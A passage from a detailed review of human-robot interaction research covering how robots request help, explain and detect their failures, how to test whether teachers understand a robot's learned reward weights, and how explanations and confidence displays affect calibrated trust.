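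The researchers then tested the method during real assembly. Sixteen people worked on a separate assembly task and helped the robots when asked. Half heard "Please help me" and the other half heard specific requests.

| Measure | "Please help me" | Specific request | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without errors | 57.1% | 77.6% | .039 |
| Problem solved within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | .174 |
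| Time to help, excluding handovers | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | .092 |

Specific requests led to significantly fewer errors, but the other two differences could be due to chance. People who heard "Please help me" could try one thing after another for a minute, and often found the answer that way. The study did not include the templates, so it shows that specific requests work better than vague ones, but not that modelling the listener improves real repairs.

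People can understand a request and still find it difficult to carry out. About half of the 102 requests were for people to hand a part to a robot, which they found hard even after practising. The paper suggests that the robot could ask them to put the part on the floor nearby instead.

### When the same failure happens again

The furniture robots told people what to do but not why. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used explanations that covered both and repeated the failures over four rounds. Fifty-five people who had never worked physically with a robot helped a Baxter robot fill a shelf. It failed with nine of the 16 objects because they did not fit its gripper, were too heavy, or belonged on a part of the shelf it could not reach.

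At the lowest level of detail, Baxter said that it couldn't place the object and told the person to do it. At the middle level, it also gave the cause. At the highest level, it also mentioned the last successful step and asked the person to put the object on the part of the shelf out of the robot's reach.

In the first round, people had little trouble fixing failed grasps, whatever explanation Baxter gave, because they could see the problem. They had more trouble when Baxter could not reach a shelf. Only 2 of 11 people put the object in the right place after the shortest explanation, compared with 20 of 33 after the most detailed one (p = .034). Khanna and colleagues think the people who got this wrong understood that Baxter could not place the object, but did not realize that the lower shelf was the one it could not reach, so they used the upper one.

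When an object was too heavy, 9 of 11 people made the right repair after the shortest explanation, 6 of 11 after the middle one and 32 of 33 after the most detailed one. The middle group was also slower than the other two. The researchers suggest that extra information can hinder people if it does not point to a remedy. The most detailed explanation added both the last success and a better request, so it is hard to tell which helped. For the shelf, at least, the request seems more likely to have helped, because it said where the object should go.

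Satisfaction after the first round did not differ significantly between the three levels (p = .29), even though success in repairing two of the three kinds of failure did.

Three groups heard the same level of detail in all four rounds, while two groups started with the most detail and then heard less. The table shows how many of the 11 people in each group put the object on the correct shelf. The labels on the paper's tables for these rounds appear to be swapped, so the order below follows the paper's text.

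| Explanations over the four rounds | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level every time | 2 | 2 |
| Middle level every time | 4 | 5 |
| Highest level every time | 8 | 8 |
| Highest once, then lowest | 7 | 4 |
| Highest, middle, lowest, then gestures only | 5 | 2 |

In the third round, people who had heard a detailed explanation earlier did better with a short one than people who had heard only short ones, but the difference was not significant and had mostly disappeared by the fourth round. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a robot can give less detail over time as long as it still gives some explanation. They also consider explanations that get shorter comparable to fully detailed ones, but 11 people per group are too few to establish that, and the group given full detail did best in both rounds. It would be safer to shorten an explanation only after the person has made that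 repair correctly, and to lengthen it again if they make a mistake. The researchers likewise suggest using people's earlier success to decide how quickly to reduce the detail.

Baxter always explained itself after failing. The furniture robots could also ask for help beforehand, because their software checked whether a step was possible before starting it, but that study did not compare the two timings. Asking early makes sense when the robot can tell that an attempt won't work, particularly if trying might spill coffee. When it can only guess, asking early will interrupt people for failures that would never have happened. A robot can also ask early by naming an unclear feature, but then it is asking the teacher what she wants, not for help with an obstacle.

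### Building an explanation from sensor records

Das and colleagues gave their network a short list of possible causes, and the furniture robots relied on motion capture. A robot in someone's kitchen will have only its own recordings. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns such recordings into text that a large language model can reason about.

Software first identifies the objects in each video frame, their states and their positions relative to each other, such as "pot inside sink". It also labels sounds. It then keeps only the moments when something changed, a sound began or ended, or the robot finished part of its task. At the end of each part, the language model GPT-4 judges from the text whether the robot achieved that part's goal. If not, the model uses the earlier record to explain the failure. If every part succeeded but the task failed, the model looks for a mistake in the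 plan.

In one example, a robot tries to put a pot of water on the stove at 44 seconds, but its gripper is empty. The record includes something dropping at 36 seconds, so the model generates the explanation that the robot dropped the pot on the way. In another example, the plan is wrong, and the robot puts the pot on one burner but turns on a different one.

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures, giving it perfect information about the objects. Human evaluators judged 88% of its explanations of execution failures and 84% of its explanations of planning failures to be correct and informative. On recordings of a real robot arm, it explained 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures. It correctly identified when 15 of the 16 execution failures happened, but failed to explain at least four of those. Without sound, it explained only 8 of the 16.

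The explanations also helped the robot's own planner, which uses the same language model. In simulation, the planner corrected 79% of execution failures with an explanation and 42% without one. In one case, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. The planner moved the cup when it had the explanation and repeated the original plan when it didn't. This tests whether an explanation leads to an actual repair, but it doesn't show that a person would have found the explanation equally useful.

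REFLECT works less well when the fault lies in fine control of the arm, because phrases such as "pot inside sink" leave out small movements. It also assumes that nobody else moves anything during the task. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which a robot narrates the key events of its work, and compares it with REFLECT. That robot had no microphone, so REFLECT ran without sound, which had helped it most with execution failures.

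### Recognising that the robot has failed

REFLECT's tests used only recordings of failures. A working robot also has to notice that it has failed, and many newer systems do this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained such a model on failures they had created by altering successful runs. They report that it achieved the best results so far on three real-world benchmarks, and that a robot completed more tasks when Guardian checked its work. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, built ViFailback, a real-world benchmark with questions about what went wrong and why. They argue that written corrections are of limited use to today's vision-language-action models, which do not follow instructions reliably.

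*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well such systems work on unfamiliar recordings. In September 2026, it compared 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, asking each one only whether the robot had succeeded. It scored them on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

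| Model | Purpose | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 |

All five specialised detectors scored lower than the general models they were built from, although Guardian was close (0.627 against 0.629). Guardian nearly matched its published results on its own test sets, so its lower score here comes from not carrying over well to other robots and tasks. In one set, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from recordings of which 79.7% were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

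The models judged attempts best when the outcome depended on which object had moved. They did little better than chance when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on attempts to assemble small parts. Zooming in on the relevant part of the image raised Gemini 3 Flash's average only from 0.773 to 0.797. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

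FailBench covers only finished attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues also describe monitors designed to detect signs of trouble inside the robot's policy while the robot is still moving. These could give a person time to step in, but they have to give up some accuracy to run quickly.

### When the explanation is fluent and wrong

A vision-language model can describe an event that never happened as clearly as a real one. In one FailBench recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty. Gemma classified the attempt as a success and described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another recording, it described the robot as holding some grapes, although two of the three camera views showed them still on the table.

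Navasardyan and colleagues found these cases by reading a small share of Gemma's errors, so the cases do not show how common such inventions are. They noticed that the model often identified the uncertain point and then assumed success anyway. Its reasoning was also longer when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average, compared with 1,464 when it was right), so a detailed explanation is not a sign of careful observation.

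FailBench did not measure how people respond to such mistakes, and Das and colleagues do not report separately how people did when the network's explanation was wrong. The likely harm is that a teacher fixes the wrong thing. Suppose a robot with the correct weight, w = 2, spills coffee on her laptop because its camera misjudged where the laptop was. If the robot says, "I didn't know the laptop mattered", she may demonstrate an extra-wide detour that adds 0.9 m to the path to gain 0.3 m of clearance. That detour is worthwhile only if w is above 3, so the robot will learn to overvalue clearance, and the camera error will remain.

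A designer can make such errors easier to catch by showing the evidence next to the explanation. The robot could draw the laptop's estimated position over the camera image, so the teacher would see at once that it was wrong. She could then correct the position and ask for a new preview. If the robot now plans a detour, the problem was its position estimate. If it still plans to go straight past the laptop when a short detour is available, it needs another demonstration.

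## Testing whether the teacher understands what the robot has learned

A teacher who has watched the robot, answered its questions and read its explanations may feel sure that she knows what it has learned. To check, an evaluator has to separate what she wants, what the robot has learned, and what she thinks it has learned. Suppose she wants w = 2. If the robot has learned w = 0 and she knows it, she understands the robot, even though it will carry coffee past her laptop. If the robot has learned w = 2 but she thinks it has learned w = 0, it will do what she wants, but she will waste time teaching it something it already knows.

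### What each test can miss

| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "How well do you understand what the robot has learned?" | Whether she is right |
| Ranking or estimating weights | "Which counts more for the robot, a short path or distance from the laptop?" | Whether she can work out what the robot will do |
| Predicting behaviour | "Draw the route it will take at this desk." | Mistakes that make no difference at this desk |
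| Choosing between behaviours | "Which of these two routes will it take?" | Whether she would have thought of that route herself |
| Estimating the success rate | "At how many of ten new desks will it do what you want?" | Which desks it will get wrong |

Self-report is the easiest test to run, but in the PR2 study it would have missed the eight people who misread the robot's gaze. Asking the teacher to choose between two routes gives a question with a right answer, but a teacher who guesses will be right half the time. With ten such questions, about one in 18 teachers who guess will get at least eight right.

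A teacher's estimate of the success rate gives the mental-model discrepancy:

discrepancy = her estimate of the robot's competence − its actual competence

A positive discrepancy means that the teacher overestimates the robot. For their simulated teachers, Huang and colleagues defined actual competence as the probability that the robot picks the right action, averaged over all situations and over the robot's belief. For example, if the robot has a 50/50 belief and the teacher wants w = 2, the robot picks the right route with probability 0.82 at the original desk and 0.50 with the laptop near the path. If these are the only two situations, its competence is 0.66, and a teacher who expects it to be right 95% of the time has a discrepancy of +0.29.

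A discrepancy of zero does not prove that the teacher understands the robot. She could correctly estimate its success rate at 66% but wrongly expect most of its mistakes at the original desk. Averages over several people can also hide errors, because one teacher's +0.3 cancels out another's −0.3. An evaluator should therefore report the average size of the discrepancy as well as its direction.

### Close in weights, wrong about the route

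If the teacher estimates the weights, the evaluator can compare her numbers with the robot's. Multiplying every weight by the same amount does not change which route is best, so a sensible measure of weight error is the angle between the two lists of weights. In the laptop example, each list consists of 1 for a short path and w for clearance, and the angle is

weight error = |arctan(believed w) − arctan(actual w)|

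Prediction agreement is the share of test scenes in which the teacher correctly predicts the robot's route. Regret, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, is the reward the robot would lose by taking the route she predicted. The table compares these measures in the second laptop scene, where the detour earns the higher reward when w exceeds 1.

| She believes | Robot has | Weight error | Her prediction | Regret |
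|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.1 | w = 0.9 | 6° | Detour (wrong) | 0.03 |
| w = 5 | w = 2 | 15° | Detour (right) | 0 |
| w = 2 | w = 0 | 63° | Detour (wrong) | 0.30 |

The teacher in the first row has the smallest weight error, but she predicts the wrong route because her estimate and the robot's weight fall on opposite sides of 1. Her mistake hardly matters, because even if 1.1 is the weight she really wants, the robot's straight run loses only 0.03 in reward. Prediction agreement counts this mistake the same as the one in the last row, although the regret in the last row is ten times as large.

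*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) similarly argues that a robot that learns by asking questions may waste them on finding exact weights, since many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

However, the mistake in the middle row would matter at another desk. If the detour added 0.9 m for the same 0.3 m of clearance, a robot with w = 2 would go straight. A teacher who believed w = 5 would predict the detour, and the regret would be 0.3. Both prediction agreement and regret depend on the scenes the evaluator picks. If nine of ten scenes resemble the original desk, a teacher who thinks that a robot with w = 0 has w = 2 will still score 90%.

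### Questions about weights and questions about behaviour

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, found no standard way of measuring how well people understand a robot's reward function, and proposed using four tests together. In the first, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions. In the second, they pick the features it uses from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and give each a relative weight. The score for both tests is

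items on both lists / items on either list

where one list is the person's and the other is the robot's. The items are features and comparisons between them, such as "clearance outweighs length".

This score does not account for the size of a difference in weight. A teacher who thinks w = 5 when the robot has w = 2 gets full marks, because clearance outweighs length either way. A teacher who thinks w = 1.1 when the robot has w = 0.9 gets the comparison backwards, so the two lists share only two items out of four and she scores 0.5. The comparison also depends on the units. If the designer measured clearance in centimetres instead of metres, a weight of 2 would become 0.02, and length would outweigh clearance even though the robot would behave as before.

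The third test asks people to choose the best of several paths according to the robot's reward function, and the score is the share they get right. In the fourth, they demonstrate what they think is the best path, and the score is

1 − regret / reward of the best path

The fourth formula works only if the best path has a positive reward. In the second laptop scene with w = 2, the detour has a reward of −0.5 and the straight route −0.8. The formula gives the straight route a score of 1.6, which is higher than the perfect score of 1. Dividing by the range between the best and worst paths avoids this.

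The 2021 paper described a plan but reported no results. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations in experiments with people. When the reward function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward function directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but workload was higher when the explanation gave full or nearly full information.

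The next most effective explanations were abstractions, which combine several features into one idea. For instance, "keeps drinks away from electronics" could stand for separate distances to a laptop, a phone and a keyboard. With complex reward functions, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings. These results contradict Sanneman and Shah's expectation that examples of the robot's behaviour would have the advantage in complex settings.

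Direct information may seem more successful than it is when a test asks people to name the features and weights, because they have just seen the answers. Asking them to predict the robot's behaviour is a fairer test because they still have to work out what the weights lead to.

Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), examined whether such measures agree with one another. She tried four of them on people and ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. The analysis pointed to two components, feature alignment (how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's) and policy alignment (how similar their choices of action are). These match the 2021 paper's division between the first two tests and the last two.

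An evaluator therefore needs at least one question of each kind. Sanneman and Shah also proposed adding all four scores together, but someone who names every feature correctly and gets every route wrong could then have the same total as someone who does moderately well at both.

The thesis also covers experiments in which people did several tasks at once. Together, the results suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low, and show that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes generating good abstractions automatically as an open problem.

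### Testing the robot instead of the teacher

A teacher's answers show what she thinks the robot has learned, but not whether it has learned what she wants. To test whether it has, Brown, Schneider and colleagues, in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020; presented at a conference in 2021), look for the smallest set of questions that rarely passes a misaligned robot or fails an aligned one, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot aligned with a person to within ε if its behaviour never loses her more than ε in expected reward, whatever situation it starts from.

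Suppose the teacher wants w = 2 and the robot will work at five desks. A detour adds 0.3 m of clearance at each desk, but the extra length differs from desk to desk.

| Extra length | Robot should take the detour if | Right answer for w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | w > 0.5 | Detour |
| 0.30 m | w > 1 | Detour |
| 0.55 m | w > 1.83 | Detour |
| 0.90 m | w > 3 | Straight |
| 1.50 m | w > 5 | Straight |

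The evaluator only needs to ask about the third and fourth desks. A robot that answers both correctly has a weight between 1.83 and 3, so it will also choose correctly at the other three. Brown and colleagues do the same with many features. Each question rules out some of the possible weights, and their software drops the questions that rule out nothing new.

To pass, the robot must rate the right route above the others. If all its weights were zero, it would rate every route the same and could pass by luck.

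In a small simulated world with an island, two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the method's assumptions. One tested whether the robot would rather reach its goal than keep walking, and the other tested whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water. For a driving task, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences. One of these tests classified every set of weights correctly with only six questions, chosen from 100 that the simulated person had answered. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

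Like Huang and colleagues' search for examples, the method assumes that the robot always does what is best under some reward function. This assumption lets the evaluator generalise from two desks to five. But a robot that learned by imitation may take the right route at both test desks and do something unrelated at the next one. If the evaluator can only observe the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it faces the same situation. In that case, Brown and colleagues use rules of thumb, such as testing situations where the wrong action would have serious consequences.

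They also assume that the person and the robot share the same features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. This assumption is false if the robot cannot tell open cups from closed ones. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complicated as necessary, that other methods can help a robot notice when one is missing, and that a test based on approximately the right features may still be useful.

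*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) argues that a pass or fail result is less helpful to someone who is still adjusting a reward function, and uses a continuous score instead. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced the score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) to assess how accurately a reward function captures a person's preferences.

The questions that best test a robot also test its teacher well. At the third and fourth desks, even a moderate error in her estimate of w can lead her to predict the wrong route.

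### Knowing when the robot learns

A teacher can also be wrong about when the robot learns. Suppose the robot stores her demonstrations during the day and updates its weights overnight. She shows it a detour, sees it go straight again, and concludes that it ignored her. She may then demonstrate a much wider detour, and that night the robot will learn from both demonstrations.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, August 2026) proposes a scale for describing such mismatches. At the lowest level, the robot never learns from the interaction. At the next, it updates once, after the whole lesson. Above that, it updates after each attempt or part of the task, and at the top it learns continuously. Hybrid levels cover robots that combine several ways of learning. An evaluator places each system on the scale twice, first by when its model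 changes and then by when the teacher sees the first sign of a change.

Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 studies selected from the 195 works cited by Baraka and colleagues. In some, the robot was not learning, but its gaze or quick reactions made it look as if it were, and people adapted their demonstrations to it. In another, the robot learned only after the lesson, but in one condition it changed position between demonstrations. People who saw this placed more importance on varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still.

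The paper classifies earlier work and does not measure any teacher's mental model. The researchers ran no experiment of their own, but inferred what teachers would have perceived from how each study conveyed the robot's updates. They also conclude that teaching is more efficient when feedback arrives at moments that suit the robot's learning, but this conclusion rests on only three studies, each with a different system.

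The scale does suggest a question missing from the other tests: "Has the robot already learned from your last demonstration?" An evaluator can check the teacher's answer against the software's record of updates. If the teacher is wrong, a message such as "I'll learn from this tonight" might help more than a better display of the weights.

### A minimal test of a display

To test whether a display improves understanding, an evaluator can give everyone the same robot with fixed weights. A random half of the participants see the display, while the others watch the same motion for the same length of time without it. This control group is necessary because plausible explanations may do little to improve understanding. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 study with 124 participants, tested two ways of explaining software that played a simple strategy game. One highlighted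 what the software was focusing on, and the other showed the types of reward it predicted. Only people who saw both had significantly better mental models than people who saw neither.

Next, every participant looks at about ten scenes that were not in the lesson. The robot should go straight in some and take the detour in others, so that participants can't do well by always giving the same answer. For each scene, the evaluator asks participants which route the robot will take, how sure they are of that prediction, and which route they would want it to take. Participants don't find out which routes the robot takes until the study is over.

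Suppose the teacher wants the detour in six scenes and the straight route in four, and expects the robot to choose as she would. The robot takes the detour in only two of the six and goes straight everywhere else. She has predicted six of the ten scenes correctly, so her prediction agreement is 60%. She expected the robot to do what she wanted in all ten scenes, but it does so in six, so her discrepancy is +0.40. The scene-by-scene answers also show that she made all her mistakes in scenes where she expected a detour and the robot went straight.

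The confidence ratings distinguish a guess from a firm mistake. Adding the rating for a right answer and subtracting it for a wrong one, as in the driving study, would encourage people to claim full confidence whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. A better rule is to ask for a probability and calculate

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. A wrong answer costs her 0.36 if she was 60% sure and 0.81 if she was 90% sure, and on average she does best by stating her real confidence. A teacher who is wrong but unsure may ask for a preview before she leaves the robot alone with her coffee. One who is wrong and sure has no reason to.

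These questions measure understanding only after the lesson. Habibian and colleagues list measuring it in real time as one of the main open challenges. Lee and colleagues come close by testing during the lesson, but every question interrupts the teacher.

The last test measures whether people correct the robot better. Each participant gives, say, three demonstrations in scenes they choose. The evaluator updates a fresh copy of the robot with each person's demonstrations and measures its regret in another set of scenes, much as Merker and colleagues scored the corrections in their May study. The evaluator must use the same update rule for both groups so that any difference in regret comes from the demonstrations.

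Making predictions first can also influence people's demonstrations, because ten scenes with a laptop in different places are a strong hint that the laptop is important. Half of each group should demonstrate first, then predict how the robot would have behaved before the update. If the display improves people's predictions but not their demonstrations, they have noticed the robot's mistake but don't know how to fix it, and the designer should add advice on where to demonstrate next.

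## Checking whether people trust the robot as much as they should

Once the teacher has an idea of what the robot has learned, she has to decide when to let it handle the coffee unsupervised. Her trust is calibrated if she relies on the robot where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable. She overtrusts it if she relies on it more than its performance justifies. A display that raises her trust can therefore help or harm her, depending on whether the robot is reliable in the situations where she starts to rely on it more.

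### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose half of the robot's scenes are familiar and half unfamiliar, and it succeeds in 90% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. In each scene, the teacher either leaves the robot alone or supervises it, and when she supervises, she always steps in before anything goes wrong. The last two columns give shares of all scenes.

| Left alone, familiar | Left alone, unfamiliar | Unsupervised failures | Unnecessary supervision |
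|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 13.5% | 18.5% |

For example, the first failure rate is half of 0.7 × 0.1 plus half of 0.7 × 0.6.

A teacher who leaves the robot alone in 70% of scenes of both kinds could raise this to 90% for both. She would supervise unnecessarily less often but meet more unsupervised failures. If she instead raises it to 90% only for the kind of scene the robot handles better and lowers it to 30% for the other, her average reliance falls to 60% and both mistakes become rarer. Lowering it to 60% for both kinds would not achieve this. She would still meet unsupervised failures in 21% of all scenes and supervise unnecessarily in 26%.

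One way to measure calibration is

gap = share of the robot's successes she leaves to it − share of its failures she leaves to it

The gap is zero whenever she treats all scenes alike, no matter how much she trusts the robot. At rates of 90% and 30%, she leaves it alone for 72% of its successes and 39% of its failures, so the gap is 33 percentage points.

How much she should rely on the robot also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If supervising takes her one minute and a spill takes five minutes to clean up, she should leave the robot alone whenever its chance of failing is below one in five. She would then supervise it only in unfamiliar scenes, which would cut unsupervised failures to 5%. If a spill would ruin the laptop, she may have to supervise the familiar scenes too, even though the robot is just as reliable as before.

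Researchers measure trust in two main ways. Rated trust is how much people say they trust the robot in a questionnaire. Observed reliance is what they do, such as following the robot's advice or taking over from it. An evaluator can use observed reliance to calculate the gap between how much people trust the robot and how much they should, but can't calculate it from a single rating of the robot as a whole.

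### Showing the situations that matter most

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose helping people place their trust by showing them how a robot acts in critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most. A situation is critical if

value of the best action − average value of all actions > t

The value of an action is the total reward the robot expects after taking it, and the designer sets the threshold t. Suppose the arm can move in three directions. On an open part of the desk, the values are −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, so the best move beats the average by 0.1. Beside the laptop, the values are −1, −4 and −4, so the best move beats the average by 2. With t = 1, only the situation beside the laptop is critical.

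These values are the robot's own estimates. A robot that has learned w = 0 will rate the three moves beside the laptop about equally, so the situation will not appear among its critical states, and the teacher would have to notice that it is missing.

The researchers tested whether people notice such problems in Pong, a video game in which two paddles bounce a ball back and forth. They made sets of critical states for a computer-controlled paddle and put a deliberate error in some of the sets. Each of 72 people saw either one set or only a statement that the policy won 95% of the time. People who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy less than those who saw a correct set, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help (all p < .0001). When a set left out an important situation, the ratings did not fall significantly. People therefore react to a visible mistake,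 but often not to a missing situation like the one beside the laptop.

In the main study, 60 people compared two neural networks that had learned to steer a car on a simulated highway. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640. The worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. A third of the participants saw ten critical states for each network, a third saw random situations, and a third watched each network drive for a minute. They then rated their trust and said, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to take control in several new situations.

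People who had seen the critical states were more likely to take control from the worse network than from the better one (p = .001), while the other two groups did not significantly distinguish between them. The kind of preview did not significantly affect how much more people said they trusted the better network (p = .1), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the main result.

But the critical states also made people less likely to take control from either network. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, but for the worse network it could be harmful. In the coffee example, suppose the teacher leaves the robot alone in 70% of all scenes before seeing a display, and in 90% of familiar scenes and 80% of unfamiliar ones afterward. She now distinguishes between them, but the share of all scenes in which the robot fails unsupervised rises from 24.5% to 28.5%. The main test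 also combined seven traffic situations, so it does not show whether people would have taken over in the ones where the worse network failed, and nobody had to take the wheel during the test.

### Telling people how sure the robot is

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, recorded people's decisions as well as their ratings. Participants searched buildings in an online simulation with a robot that went ahead of them and reported whether each building was safe. They then chose whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. If they entered a dangerous building without it, they died in the simulation and had to search the whole town again.

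One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, which made 16.7% of its reports wrong. Each version gave one of three kinds of report: its verdict alone, its verdict and a confidence level such as 78%, or its verdict and what each sensor had detected. The analysis covered 140 people, 68 of whom worked with the faulty robot.

| Faulty robot's report | Rated trust (1–7) | Reports followed | Correct decisions | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
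|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78% | 57% |
| With confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 96% | 28% |
| With sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 91% | 34% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that the robot was wrong equally often in each group. With verdicts only, for instance, people followed a correct report in (74.2 + 71.9 − 16.7) / 2 = 64.7% of all decisions. The robot was right 83.3% of the time, so people followed 78% of its correct reports.

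The ratings suggest that people who got explanations overtrusted the faulty robot, but their decisions suggest otherwise. With either explanation, people rated the faulty robot's ability at just over 6, close to the 6.2 to 6.6 that others gave the perfect robot. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the robot overall, but people who got them apparently followed it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The difference between those two rates rose from about 21 percentage points with verdicts only to about 68 with confidence levels. People who heard only verdicts would have done better by always following the robot, which was right 83.3% of the time.

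Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. That extra trust is reasonable if people were rating the robot together with its warnings, but they would be wrong to trust the same robot as much with its confidence display switched off.

The confidence levels helped people know when to be careful because they were lower when the robot was wrong. When the broken camera missed a gunman, the robot's other sensors still worked, so the evidence often conflicted. People who saw a confidence level said they understood the robot's decision-making much better than people who saw only verdicts (5.51 against 3.66 out of 7), but they could not have learned from the robot's report that the camera was broken.

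A smaller study also found that a confidence display could improve decisions. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), operators could change how much control they left to a robot as its reliability varied. Sixteen people saw how confident the robot was, eight on each of two kinds of display. According to Yanco's slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, which cover the study, the feedback did not change how much people trusted the robot, but they divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. For a teacher with both hands on the robot's arm, the extra work could outweigh the benefit.

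### When a display raises trust in the same behaviour

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, asked which explanations increase trust. Their Baxter robot had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety locks. All 150 participants watched videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. Four of the five groups also saw an explanation: the robot's plan as it worked, the forces on its gripper, both, or a written summary at the end. Participants then rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle, and predicted its actions in a new video without an explanation.

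| Explanation | Rated trust (0–100) | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

Showing the plan, with or without the forces, significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy compared with no explanation. The written summary improved predictions (p = .036) but not trust.

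Every group had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, so the ten extra points of trust did not come from seeing it perform better. The extra trust might still be justified if the plan showed that the failure was unusual. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with how often the robot opened that bottle, or let people decide when to rely on it.

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. This measure is misleading for checking whether people trust the robot as much as they should, because a teacher who correctly predicts that the arm will pass 10 cm from her laptop has a good reason not to trust it.

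Designers should not choose explanations by how much trust they produce. Force signals were essential for opening the bottle with the most complicated lock, but showing them to people did not significantly raise trust. A designer who wanted the highest trust rating with the least clutter would show only the plan and leave out force information that could matter when the grip goes wrong.

People can come to trust a robot more even when it fails every time. Huang reports that in the study where robots acted out movements they could not complete, people rated the robot's trustworthiness at 3.4 out of 5 when its motion showed why it had failed, and at 2.7 when it just repeated the failing action. They may have been right to prefer a robot that makes its limits clear, but it was no more able to lift the cup, so it would be wrong to read the higher rating as a judgement of its strength.

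The review by Habibian and colleagues lists increased trust among the benefits of robots that communicate what they have learned. Increased trust alone does not show that people's trust is better calibrated. In their chair-assembly study, for example, the display that raised trust was not the one that helped the robot learn most. Asking people only how much they trust a robot does not show whether they trust it in the right situations. Withholding information does not necessarily make people cautious either. In the online sorting study, people tended to overestimate the learner when it did not show its confidence.

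### Following a robot that has already failed

People may keep relying on a robot even after seeing it make mistakes. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot guided volunteers to a meeting room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly.

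GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the research institute's own account, reports 42 volunteers, including those in follow-up tests. In some of the follow-up tests, an experimenter told volunteers that the robot had broken down. Volunteers began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

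This experiment is strong evidence that people under pressure may follow a robot even when they know it made a mistake earlier. It is weaker evidence that they were foolish to do so, because they knew they were in a study and may have thought that a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" could know the exits even if it had trouble finding a meeting room. The robot also gave no explanations, so the experiment does not show that explanations cause overtrust.

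The emergency seems to have made a difference. GTRI reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the 2021 review *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency and need to test real robots in realistic conditions. A teacher at her desk is under much less pressure, but the pressure may rise when the cup starts to tip.

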